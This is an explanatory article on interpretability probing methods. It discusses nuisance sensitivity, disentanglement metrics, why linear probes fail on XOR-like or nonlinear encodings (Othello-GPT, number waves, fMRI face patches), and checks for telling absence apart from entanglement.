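| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |

Both probes rank every positive example above every negative one, so both have an AUC of 1, and a cut-off of 0.9 gives both 100% accuracy. Accuracy on these four cases therefore can't distinguish the probes, even though changing only the nuisance property moves the second probe's score by 0.8, which is 80% of the average gap between the target's two classes when the properties are independent.

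### Equally accurate probes, unequal sensitivity

Klein measured how often this happens with real probes on two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. He trained 70 ordinary linear probes in each of four settings, varying the layer, training method and strength of regularisation. The target and nuisance matched in 90% of the training examples. In the restaurant reviews, for instance, 90% of the reviewers who liked the service also liked the food.

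He then edited the test texts to change only the nuisance. People had already written such edits for the restaurant reviews, and a language model wrote the others. Two language models, one of them the model that had written those edits, then judged every edit, and Klein kept only those that both accepted. Nuisance sensitivity is the average change in the probe's score, divided by the average gap between the target's classes:

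$$\mathrm{CF}_N=\frac{\text{mean change in score when only } N \text{ changes}}{\text{mean score gap between the classes of } T}$$

A value of 0 means that changing the nuisance produces no net shift in the score, and a value of 1 means that it moves the score as far as changing the target would. The table gives the range of values among probes whose AUC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, within a margin of 0.01.

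| Texts | Target | Nuisance | Sensitivity, Qwen | Sensitivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews (CEBaB) | Service sentiment | Food sentiment | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Biographies (BiasBios) | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Amazon reviews | Negative sentiment | First person | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
| Amazon reviews | Negative sentiment | Negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

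Rewriting only what a restaurant reviewer said about the food moved the "service" score of the nine best Qwen probes more than halfway to the other class. Replacing neutral words with synonyms barely moved the scores in any setting. More accurate probes were not consistently less sensitive to other properties. Among competitive probes, the rank correlation between accuracy and sensitivity ran from −0.61 to +0.38, depending on the setting.

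The restaurant figures come from only 86 pairs of texts, because the judges rejected most of the 210 edits. Including the rejected edits makes the probes look even more sensitive, though some of those edits changed more than the food. Two other language models flagged 12% to 22% of the accepted negation edits for changing the opinion or a fact, or for breaking the text.

### Correlated data and overlapping directions

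A little vector arithmetic shows why correlated training data produces such probes. Suppose the target adds a vector $u$ to the representation and the nuisance adds a vector $v$, both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. A simple linear probe takes the difference between the average vectors of the two classes as its weights. If target and nuisance match 90% of the time, the positive class has an average of $u+0.9v$ and the negative class $0.1v$. The weights are therefore

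$$w=u+0.8v$$

and the score is $T+0.8N$, exactly as in the table of four cases. The representation keeps the two properties perfectly separate here, and the mixing comes entirely from the training data. In Klein's noisy simulation of this situation, every ordinary type of probe had a sensitivity of about 0.75.

The Amazon reviews support this explanation. Reviewers use the first person about equally often in positive and negative reviews, while negation is twice as common in negative ones. If probes absorbed the natural associations of language, negation should have affected them more. But when Klein imposed the same 90% match on both, competitive probes were more sensitive to the first person (median 0.12 to 0.17) than to negation (0.05 to 0.06). With balanced training data, the net shifts for gender, negation and first person shrank to within 0.08 of zero among the most accurate probes.

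Food and service were harder to separate because their directions overlap. With balanced data, the difference between class averages is $u$, and changing the nuisance property changes the probe's score by $u\cdot v$, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. In the restaurant reviews, this cosine was 0.65 to 0.83. It predicted the food sensitivity of difference-of-averages probes with a mean error of 0.11.

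Overlap doesn't make a clean score impossible. The weights $u-(u\cdot v)v$ ignore the nuisance completely, but at a cosine of 0.8 they leave only 60% of the original distance between the classes, so noise causes more errors. Logistic regression can partly find such a compromise by itself. When Klein trained it on balanced restaurant reviews, the chosen probes had net sensitivities of 0.13 on Qwen and zero on Gemma. The much larger shifts under correlated training therefore don't show that either model fuses food with service. (A small average can hide opposite shifts in individual reviews, however, and some of these remained.)

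### How far selection helps

When researchers can't collect balanced data, they can still change how they choose probes. Klein compared choosing the probe with the highest AUC on development data to choosing the one that best predicts the target on examples where the target and nuisance labels disagree. The second method requires nuisance labels but no edited texts. For Qwen, it lowered average sensitivity from 0.69 to 0.54 on restaurant reviews and from 0.22 to 0.13 on biographies. Average AUC fell by at most 0.012 in any setting.

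Adding probes trained after removing the nuisance direction helped more. The same selection rule then reduced sensitivity to 0.34 on restaurant reviews and 0.03 on biographies. But 0.34 is still substantial, and neither method protects against an unlabeled nuisance. The disagreement test can also be misleading on its own, because a score of $-N$ ranks the disagreement cases perfectly even though it contains no information about the target.

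### Four measures of disentanglement

Representation learning researchers separately measure several things that probing papers tend to combine. Eastwood and Williams (2018) proposed measures of disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, and *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) added a measure of explicitness. All four measures require data with known underlying properties.

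The researcher trains a probe for each of $K$ properties on a representation with $L$ coordinates. Let $R_{ij}$ be the relative importance of coordinate $i$ for predicting property $j$, scaled so that the importances for each property add up to 1. Let $P_{ij}$ be the same numbers rescaled to add up to 1 for each coordinate. Then

$$D_i=1+\sum_{j=1}^{K}P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij},\qquad C_j=1+\sum_{i=1}^{L}R_{ij}\log_L R_{ij}$$

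Disentanglement, $D_i$, is 1 if coordinate $i$ helps to predict only one property and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. Completeness, $C_j$, is 1 if a single coordinate predicts property $j$ and 0 if all of them contribute equally. The two scores differ if, for example, two of four neurons contribute equally to predicting one property and the other two contribute equally to predicting another. Disentanglement is then 1, but completeness is 0.5.

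Informativeness is $I_j=1-\text{loss}$, where the loss is the average prediction error of a probe with enough capacity to extract everything available. Explicitness measures how much capacity that takes. The researcher trains probes of increasing capacity, from $\kappa_{\min}$ to $\kappa_{\max}$, and plots their held-out loss. If $A_j$ is the area between this curve and its own lowest point, then

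$$E_j=1-\frac{A_j}{\tfrac12(\kappa_{\max}-\kappa_{\min})(\ell_{\text{base}}-\ell_{\text{best}})}$$

where $\ell_{\text{base}}$ is the loss of a trivial predictor and $\ell_{\text{best}}$ the lowest possible loss. Explicitness is 1 if the smallest probe already does as well as any larger one, and 0 if the loss falls in a straight line from $\ell_{\text{base}}$ to $\ell_{\text{best}}$ as capacity grows. It doesn't measure how much information there is. A noisy copy of the properties can have an explicitness of 1, because larger probes can't remove the noise.

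For the pair rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron is equally important for both properties, so disentanglement and completeness are both 0. Informativeness and explicitness are both 1, since a linear probe makes no errors. Eastwood and colleagues tested a similar mixture of the labels for a set of robot-arm photographs. With MLP probes, informativeness and explicitness were 1.0, while disentanglement was 0.13 and completeness was 0.22. With random forests, explicitness fell to 0.72. The decision trees in a random forest split on one coordinate at a time, which makes a rotation hard for them to undo.

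The accuracy of a sufficiently powerful probe estimates informativeness. A linear probe's accuracy is one point on the loss-capacity curve, so a low score may reflect low informativeness, low explicitness or both. Neither accuracy estimates disentanglement or completeness, which depend on how the probe's weights are distributed across neurons. These measures also don't replace a test for nuisance sensitivity. If one neuron encoded $T$ and another encoded $N$, all four measures could be perfect, but a probe trained on data where $T$ and $N$ are correlated could still compute $T+0.8N$.

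Whether low disentanglement matters depends on what the representation is for. Across 30 representations of the robot-arm photographs, explicitness measured with MLPs correlated at 0.96 with the performance of linear probes on new tasks. Disentanglement and completeness were much weaker predictors.

### Separate features can have overlapping effects

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied these measures to language models. They generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and controlled the correlation between particular values, such as positive sentiment and science. They compared probes with several kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to express each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large set.

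The SAE features scored high on disentanglement, because most responded to one concept, but low on completeness, because each concept was spread over many features. They also scored high on informativeness and explicitness. When a probe could use only a limited number of features, its accuracy generally levelled off at about ten.

The linear probes identified their own concepts better than the SAEs did at correlations below 0.9, and their scores stayed steady up to a correlation of 0.5. These scores measure how closely a probe's output follows its own concept, but not whether it also follows another. When Klein matched food and service in 70% of the training reviews, a correlation of 0.4, the most accurate Qwen probes still had food sensitivities of 0.15 to 0.54.

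Mueller and colleagues also changed the features to see how much other concepts would change. For each concept, they took the SAE feature that correlated with it best, set it to five times its highest activation in the training data, and measured the effects with probes on the model's final layer. They defined selectivity as the change in the target concept divided by the total change in the values of all the other concepts. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across SAE types and models. At 0.25, the other concepts together changed four times as much as the target, although that total covers at least seven values.

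The features hardly interacted. Changing two at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects (R-squared of at least 0.98 between predicted and actual changes). But each feature affected several concepts by itself. Part of this spillover could come from the size of the intervention or from the final-layer probes, which might also respond to things other than their target concepts. Even so, the result is a good reason not to infer from a high disentanglement score that one concept can be changed without affecting the others.

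### Predicting the activations from the properties

Comparing probe accuracies also doesn't show which properties contribute more to a representation. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Beyond Decodability* with wav2vec2, a speech model. With all classes weighted equally, linear probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. The tasks differ in difficulty and number of classes, so these scores don't show that the speaker matters more to the representation.

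Their encoding probe works in the opposite direction. It uses linear regression to predict the model's activations from a collection of known properties of the input, including its acoustics, speech sounds, speaker, grammar and words. The researchers then remove one group of properties, refit the regression and measure how much worse it gets:

$$\text{contribution of group } j = R^2_{\text{all groups}}-R^2_{\text{all groups except } j}$$

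This puts every group on the same scale and accounts for correlations between the groups. If the remaining properties predict the activations equally well, the removed group is counted as contributing nothing.

In the original wav2vec2, speech sounds and acoustics each contributed more to the variation in the activations than the speaker's identity did, despite the probe accuracies. The contrast was sharper in a version trained to identify speakers. In its top layers, removing the speaker's identity left nearly all the variation unexplained, while removing speech sounds made almost no difference. Yet an ordinary probe could decode speech sounds from those layers well above the majority-class baseline, even though they accounted for a negligible part of the representation.

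Shen and colleagues also used the method to test whether grammar is decodable from BERT only because words reveal it. Removing the grammatical properties from the regression made the activations harder to predict, even when the regression still had fastText vectors for the words. This is evidence against that explanation. But fastText vectors ignore context, so some of the effect attributed to grammar may come from differences in meaning between contexts.

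An encoding probe measures each property's share of the variation, not whether different neurons carry different properties. In the opening example, each of the two independent properties would contribute half of the variation both before and after the rotation.

### Do single neurons mix concepts?

For several years, most researchers expected individual neurons to mix concepts. Anthropic (2023) described many neurons as "polysemantic", meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated inputs, and gave the example of a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. This view helped make SAEs popular.

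Several results from 2026 suggest that the mixing is less severe, at least in the hidden units of a transformer's MLP blocks. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that these neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAEs provide. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. Cammarata calls the audits behind these estimates preliminary and says the figures depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job.

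The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), groups a neuron's activations by their role in the model's computation. In the one model it studies, most neurons have a single or dominant role, though some are genuinely polysemantic.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic examined what neurons add to the model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron can still produce the same output for inputs that look unrelated. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

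These findings don't mean that a few neurons are enough to understand a prediction. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the number grew from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. This measures how many neurons take part in a prediction, so it doesn't directly test Cammarata's estimate of how many have a single function.

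We also can't conclude much from these findings about most probes, because most probes don't read MLP neurons. They usually read the residual stream, the running vector that every layer adds its output to. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this kind of compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because the residual stream needs it more. In Llama-3.1-8B, nearly 459,000 MLP neurons write to a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. At most 4,096 of their output directions can be perpendicular to one another, so even if every neuron represented only one property, a probe on the residual stream could still encounter the kind of overlap that Klein found between food and service.

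## Why can a probe fail on information that is there?

Sometimes a representation determines a property completely, yet a probe for that property does no better than guessing. The smallest example is the XOR of two numbers, each 0 or 1, when the representation consists of just those numbers and the four combinations are equally common:

| First number | Second number | Property |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no |
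| 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | no |

As in the earlier example of opposite signs, the representation contains the full 1 bit of information about the property, but a linear probe learns to predict a 50% probability of "yes" for every input.

### When can a linear probe beat a constant guess?

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found the exact condition for this kind of failure. They proved that no linear probe has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when every class has the same average vector:

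$$\mathbb{E}[R\mid T=t]=\mathbb{E}[R]\qquad\text{for every class } t$$

Here $R$ is the representation and $T$ is the property. A loss is convex if the loss at the average of several outputs is never more than the average of their losses. Cross-entropy and squared error, which researchers use to train most probes, are convex. An equivalent condition is that no coordinate of the representation covaries with the class labels.

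One direction of the proof takes a single line. For a linear probe with weights $W$ and constant $b$,

$$\mathbb{E}[L(WR+b,\,T)]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[L(W\,\mathbb{E}[R\mid T]+b,\,T)]\;=\;\mathbb{E}[L(W\,\mathbb{E}[R]+b,\,T)]$$

The inequality follows from convexity, which guarantees that replacing every vector with its class average can't increase the expected loss. If the class averages are all equal, this replacement makes all the vectors identical, so the probe gives the same output for each. Its loss on the real vectors is therefore at least that of some constant guess.

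Conversely, if two classes have different average vectors $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$, some linear probe achieves lower cross-entropy than the best constant guess. That guess assigns the first class a probability of $p$, its share of the examples. At that guess, where all the probe's weights are zero, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is $-p(1-p)(\mu_1-\mu_0)$, so a small step in the direction $\mu_1-\mu_0$ lowers the loss.

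A linear probe fails on XOR even though the two classes have no points in common. The "yes" points (0, 1) and (1, 0) average to (0.5, 0.5), and so do the "no" points (0, 0) and (1, 1). A linear probe can use only a difference between the class averages, and here there is none.

The theorem also gives a way to check a probe's training. If the class averages clearly differ in a large sample but a linear probe has the same loss as a constant guess, something went wrong in fitting the probe.

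Accuracy is not a convex loss, so a hand-placed threshold can still beat guessing. A probe that adds the two numbers and answers "yes" whenever the sum is above 0.5 is right on three of the four points, for an accuracy of 75%. Training doesn't find this rule because its one mistake adds too much to the loss. If the probe uses $2\times\text{sum}-1$ as its log-odds, it gives the correct answer a probability of 73% on three points, for a loss of 0.45 bits each. On (1, 1) it gives the wrong answer a probability of 95%, for a loss of 4.4 bits. The average loss is 1.44 bits, worse than the 1 bit from answering "50% yes" every time.

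AUC isn't a convex loss either, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that some linear scores can rank examples better than chance even when the class averages are equal. For example, suppose the positive examples have the values 1, 1, 1 and −3, and every negative example is 0. Both averages are 0, but the value ranks a positive example above a negative one three-quarters of the time, so its AUC is 0.75. A probe fitted to the optimum with cross-entropy would give every example the same score, so its AUC on the fitting data would be exactly 0.5.

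When a well-trained linear probe performs at chance, we can safely conclude that the classes have nearly the same average vector, but not that the information is absent from the representation.

### A property stored as distance from zero

A probe can fail in this way on one feature of a small text classifier from an interpretability puzzle. The classifier detects whether a short text contains each of eight things, such as a question, a food, a country or a person, with more than 95% accuracy on each. A pre-trained encoder turns the text into 384 numbers, and a five-layer network turns those into eight yes/no answers.

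An experimenter trained linear and MLP probes on the 64 outputs of the network's second layer. For seven of the features, both probes had an AUC of at least 0.995. For country, the linear probe's AUC was 0.487 and the MLP probe's was 0.987. The country information must be present in the 64 outputs, because the later layers receive nothing else and the network's output for country is still correct more than 95% of the time.

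The experimenter then looked for the form in which the layer stores the feature, starting with simple explanations:

- **A combination of other features.** Country might have been the XOR, AND or OR of two of the others. The best of the 63 combinations matched the country labels on only 51.2% of texts.
- **A single cluster.** Assigning each vector to the class with the nearer average was right 49.5% of the time, as one would expect if the two averages nearly coincide.
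- **Length.** Vectors for texts that mention a country were shorter on average. Length alone gave an AUC of 0.79, so it explained part of the pattern.

A quadratic probe came next. It scores a vector $h$ as

$$s(h)=h^\top A h+w^\top h+b$$

where the matrix $A$ lets the probe use squares and products of coordinates. On the eight directions in which the vectors varied most, its AUC was 0.973. The eigenvalues of $A$ measure how strongly the squared position along each of its axes affects the score. One eigenvalue, −8.47, was more than three times as large as any other. Its negative sign means that moving away from zero along that axis, in either direction, makes "country" less likely.

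That axis was close to the direction the linear probe used for food, with a cosine similarity of 0.87. The squared position along the food direction alone predicted country with an AUC of 0.976.

One axis can hold both features. In an invented example, texts about food sit at +3 if they don't mention a country and +0.5 if they do, while texts that aren't about food sit at −3 and −0.5 respectively. The sign gives the food label and the distance from zero gives the country label. Food and country were statistically independent in the data, with 365 to 386 texts in each of the four combinations, so the average position would be close to zero with or without a country. A linear probe would recover the food label perfectly but not the country label at all.

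The linear probe had the right vectors and labels, but it failed because a linear function can't compute a distance from zero. Because the classifier came from a puzzle, the case shows that a network can store a feature this way, but not how often networks do.

### Numbers stored as waves

In the country case, an MLP probe revealed the problem immediately. Trying a more flexible probe doesn't always work, as research on numbers suggests.

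In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) gave LLaMA-2 and Mistral models addition questions and trained linear probes to read the numbers from the models' vectors. The numbers had between 2 and 10 digits, so the probes predicted each number's base-2 logarithm. The predictions correlated very closely with the true values at every layer, but fewer than half came within 1% of the true number.

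A probe can have a high correlation and still be imprecise when the numbers cover such a wide range. The logarithms of numbers spread like these have a standard deviation of about 8.6, so a probe with an R-squared of 0.9999 would still have a typical error of about 0.086 on the log scale, or about 6% of the number itself.

Zhu and colleagues left open whether the models encode numbers in a more complex, nonlinear way or simply do not encode them precisely. They then tried MLP probes with 256 hidden units, found no clear advantage, and concluded that the encoding is linear or nearly so. This result does not show that the encoding is imprecise, because an MLP must learn to decode the numbers from its training examples, about 7,200 here, and may fail even when a network of its size could represent a suitable function.

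Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, instead built a guess about the encoding into the probe. Earlier work had found wave-like patterns in how models represent numbers. Kadlčík and colleagues studied Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models, whose vocabularies have one token for each integer from 0 to 999, and probed the input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before any layer processes them. They compared four probes:

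$$\begin{aligned}
f_{\text{lin}}(x)&=a^\top x+b\\
f_{\text{log}}(x)&=\exp(a^\top x+b)-1\\
f_{\text{sin}}(x)&=(W_{\text{out}}S)^\top(W_{\text{in}}x)\\
f_{\text{bin}}(x)&=(W_{\text{out}}B)^\top(W_{\text{in}}x)
\end{aligned}$$

Here $x$ is the embedding, and $a$, $b$, $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are learned during training. The linear and logarithmic probes output a value, which the researchers rounded to the nearest integer. The sinusoidal and binary probes score every candidate integer from 0 to 999 and output the one with the highest score. For each candidate, the table $S$ lists fixed sine and cosine values at many frequencies, and $B$ lists its binary digits. $W_{\text{in}}$ compresses the embedding to 100 numbers, $W_{\text{out}}$ converts each candidate's entries in $S$ or $B$ to 100 numbers, and the score measures how well the two sets match.

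The sinusoidal description works like a set of clocks. If one hand goes round once every 10 numbers and another once every 1,000, the fast hand shows the last digit and the slow hand shows the approximate size, so together they identify the number. A sine and a cosine give the position of each hand. But the value is not a weighted sum of these sines and cosines, because the fast hand points the same way for 3, 13 and 993. A linear regression can therefore follow the value roughly and still miss the exact integer. The sinusoidal probe calculates where all the hands should point for each candidate number and picks the best match.

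The sinusoidal probe is still a linear classifier, because each candidate's score is a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates. An ordinary linear classifier with 1,000 classes could not identify held-out numbers, because each number has only one embedding and the classifier would have no training examples of those numbers. The sinusoidal probe can identify them because its table $S$ relates the numbers to one another.

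A probe with so much built in could succeed without any information from the embeddings, so Kadlčík and colleagues tested it with two controls. In one, they replaced the embeddings with random Gaussian vectors. In the other, they shuffled the real embeddings so that each was paired with the wrong number. Accuracy was zero in both cases. They also split the numbers into 20 groups and tested the probes on numbers left out of training.

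The sinusoidal probe recovered held-out numbers almost perfectly from nearly every model and consistently beat the other three. A researcher who tried only the linear and logarithmic probes on these embeddings would have greatly underestimated how precisely the models represent numbers, again because the probes used the wrong function.

This doesn't fully settle what happened in the 2024 experiment. LLaMA-2 splits a number into separate digits, and Zhu and colleagues probed the model's internal layers with much larger numbers. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, closed part of this gap. They probed every layer of six models while the models read ordinary text about topics such as medicine and cooking. They also added a new probe that learns the frequency, height and starting point of each wave:

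$$f_{\text{param-sin}}(x)=S^\top(W_{\text{in}}x),\qquad S=w_a\sin(w_\phi+w_f r^\top)$$

where $r$ lists the candidate numbers and $w_f$, $w_a$ and $w_\phi$ set the frequencies, heights and starting points. The multiplication by $w_a$ scales each wave separately. Both sinusoidal probes exceeded 80% accuracy on unseen numbers in all but two cases, and 90% in most. The lower scores were mainly at the first and last layers, where the information about a number was spread over many more components.

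Even the right kind of probe can fail if its training examples are too narrow. In Llama 3.2 1B, sinusoidal probes trained only on artificial arithmetic prompts worked on similar prompts but did poorly on ordinary text, while probes trained on ordinary text worked on both. So Štefánik and colleagues treat the best probe's accuracy as a lower bound on how precisely a model represents numbers.

One model doesn't fit the pattern. The embeddings of OLMo 2 32B show little of the wave structure, and the sinusoidal probe does badly on them. Yet the model is good at arithmetic:

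| Model | Addition errors (%) | Subtraction errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 22.21 | 28.08 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.12 | 0.36 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.24 | 0.01 |

The addition problems used pairs of numbers below 500, and the embeddings were the model's only source of information about which numbers it had received. It couldn't have got 99.95% of the sums right unless those embeddings distinguished nearly all the numbers, so the low probe score can't mean that the information is absent. Kadlčík and colleagues did not find out what form the information takes, and they acknowledge that their method works only when researchers already know what structure to look for.

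### Othello and the choice of labels

Lee and colleagues list several waves and circles in their survey, including circular representations of the months in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. A probe's success on a circle can also depend on the labels. If the twelve months were evenly spaced around a perfect circle, a linear classifier could name every one of them, because each month lies furthest out in its own direction. But the odd-numbered months and the even-numbered months would both average to the centre, so by the equal-means theorem, a linear probe for "odd or even" could do no better than a constant guess on the same vectors.

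The best-known case of this problem involves the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its training data contained only the list of squares played, without the board or the rules, but its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

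Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than the 27% to 29% on an untrained network. MLP probes got the error down to 1.7%, against about 25% on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that if the model represents the board, the representation "does not have a simple linear form".

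Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the model and the linear probe but changed the labels. Instead of black and white, they labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The table gives the percentage of squares that each probe classified correctly:

| Probe and labels | After layer 1 | After layer 3 | After layer 6 |
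|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 74.8 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| MLP, black/white/empty | 88.6 | 96.3 | 98.7 |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 94.8 | 98.3 | 99.6 |

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same result, with linear probes for the relative labels reaching 99.5%.

The original linear probes failed for the same reason as the XOR probe. Let $m$ be $+1$ for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ for one that belongs to the opponent. Let $p$ be $+1$ when it is black's turn and $-1$ when it is white's. Then a disc's colour is

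$$c=m\times p$$

with $+1$ for black and $-1$ for white. A black disc is mine on black's turn and yours on white's. If the vector contains $m$ and $p$ separately, and all four combinations are equally common, black and white discs have the same average vector. An MLP probe can combine the two, but a linear probe can't.

This also explains why the linear probes scored as high as they did. Slightly over half the squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would be right about 76% of the time. Their linear probes on this model scored between 77% and 80%, so they had probably learned which squares were occupied and very little about the colour of the discs on them.

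The relative labels suit the game because a move's legality depends on which discs belong to the player making it, not on their colour. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads in the model that attend only to the current player's earlier moves, or only to the opponent's.

A floor helps to show how much of each probe's score reflects the model's tracking of the board. To set one, *How High Is 0.6?* trained classifiers on a record of who had placed each disc, without simulating the colour changes. This gave a floor of 0.80 accuracy on the black/white/empty labels and 0.81 on the relative ones. The linear probe scored 0.74 on the black/white/empty labels, which is below the floor, and 0.99 on the relative labels, which recovers 92% of the headroom above it. Since the classifiers did about equally well on both sets of labels, the probe's improvement can't be explained only by the relative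 labels being easier to predict.

Linear probes failed in this case because the researchers used the wrong labels. They first trained the probes to predict a property that combines the board with whose turn it is, but linear probes can read the board almost perfectly. An MLP probe can compensate for poorly chosen labels, although its success alone doesn't reveal the simpler description. There is no general method for finding the right labels. A researcher who tries many may find some that score well by chance, so the chosen labels need testing on new data.

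### Faces that brain scans miss

Neuroscientists have documented a failure that occurred even though both the labels and the type of classifier were adequate. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in voxels, small cubes of brain tissue that each contain many neurons. Researchers train classifiers on the pattern across voxels, much as they train probes on a model's activations.

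In his doctoral thesis, *Studying Conscious and Unconscious Vision with fMRI*, Dubois (2013) used such classifiers to look for brain regions that recognise a familiar person in any form, such as a picture, a name or a voice. He found no significant evidence of such regions, even where electrode recordings from human patients had shown single neurons that respond this way. He then used a dataset from macaque monkeys to check the method against recordings from individual neurons.

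The macaque brain has several small patches that respond mainly to faces. Other researchers had recorded neurons in these patches while monkeys looked at photographs of 25 people from eight viewpoints. Dubois trained linear classifiers on these recordings, using 68 neurons from the middle patches, 105 from a patch further forward called AL and 159 from the frontmost patch, AM. The classifiers identified both the viewpoint and the person above chance in every set, and they identified the person best from AM.

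*Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA* (Dubois, de Berker and Tsao, 2015) reports that classifiers could easily read the viewpoint from fMRI scans in all the face patches. The classifiers could not read the person's identity, although neurons in the front patches represented it very strongly. The contrast was most striking in AL, where the neurons carry both kinds of information.

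The scans did reveal the viewpoint, so a faulty scanner or a generally inadequate classifier can't explain the failure. Dubois and colleagues attribute it to how the neurons are arranged. Neurons that prefer the same viewpoint tend to lie close together, while those that prefer the same person are more scattered. Neuroskeptic, in *Single-Unit Recordings Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA?*, compares this to a person with poor eyesight, who might miss grains of sand spread over a surface but notice them in a pile.

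Suppose, as a simplification, that a voxel's signal is the average activity of 10,000 neurons, each of which responds with 1 to its preferred face and 0 to the other. If 90% of them prefer face A, the signal is 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. If each neuron's preference is random, about half prefer each face, and the two signals typically differ by only about 0.01. If exactly half prefer each face, the signals are identical. Each neuron distinguishes the faces perfectly in all three cases, even though the average may not.

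One weakness of the comparison is that only one monkey had both recordings and scans, while four had recordings and five had scans, according to Neuroskeptic's account. However, the face patches are very similar across monkeys. Dubois also analysed 28 neurons from the AM patch of one of the scanned monkeys, using different photographs, and could decode both viewpoint and identity from them. The recordings may still overstate how common such neurons are, because the experimenters had looked for neurons with particular properties.

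The probe failed here because the scan's resolution was too coarse. If averaging within voxels removed the information about identity, the neurons still carry that information but the scan does not, and no choice of function or labels can recover it. Averaging a language model's vectors over a sentence can lose information in the same way, so a probe's low accuracy on the averaged vector is little evidence about the vectors at individual tokens.

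## How can absence be told apart from entanglement?

A low probe score doesn't show whether a property is absent or entangled. Language models rarely, if ever, give two different prompts the same vector at the last token, so a property that the prompt determines is very unlikely to be absent there. Absence is more plausible for facts the model may never have learned, for positions before the relevant words, and for vectors averaged over a text. In other cases, the practical question is how hard the information is to extract.

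Six checks help to explain a low score:

1. Check that the model can do a task that involves the property.
2. Run a positive control, which tests the same probe on a property known to be present.
3. Draw a learning curve to see whether the score is still rising with more training data.
4. Try other layers and positions.
5. Climb a ladder of increasingly flexible probe families, with a control task at each rung.
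6. Work out how large an effect the experiment could have missed.

The first check is sometimes enough. OLMo 2 32B's skill at arithmetic, for example, settled the question for its number embeddings. But if a model fails the task, a low probe score may only mean that the model lacks the information.

### A probe that could not read the prompt

In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) tested whether a language model represents the path it is about to reject. Each prompt described a small maze as a list of rules about which state leads to which, with rewards at the ends. The model had to answer with action A or B, each of which led into a separate branch. Sion checked whether the model's vector just before the answer represented the second state on the rejected branch.

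Three models failed the competence check. Qwen3-4B chose correctly in 9 of 16 two-step mazes, below the required 70%, and two larger models did about as badly. Gemma-4-31B solved all 60 two-step mazes and 48 of 60 four-step ones. These results made it worth probing but didn't prove that the target was present, because a model can work out which branch has the higher reward without tracking every state along the way.

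The probe gave each of six candidate states $c$ a score,

$$s(c\mid z)=z^\top U V^\top e(c)$$

where $z$ is the vector before the answer, $U$ and $V$ are learned matrices, and $e(c)$ is the average input embedding of the tokens in the candidate's label. The matrices translate the vector and the label into a small shared space, where the probe compares them.

The mazes came in pairs with the same correct choice but different rejected branches. A pair counted as a success only if the probe was right about both mazes, so independent random guesses would succeed 1 time in 36, or 0.028. Sion preregistered the probe, the layer and the pass mark, then opened the sealed test data once. On 293 pairs, the probe scored 0.020. A baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's choice, but none of its activations, scored 0.195.

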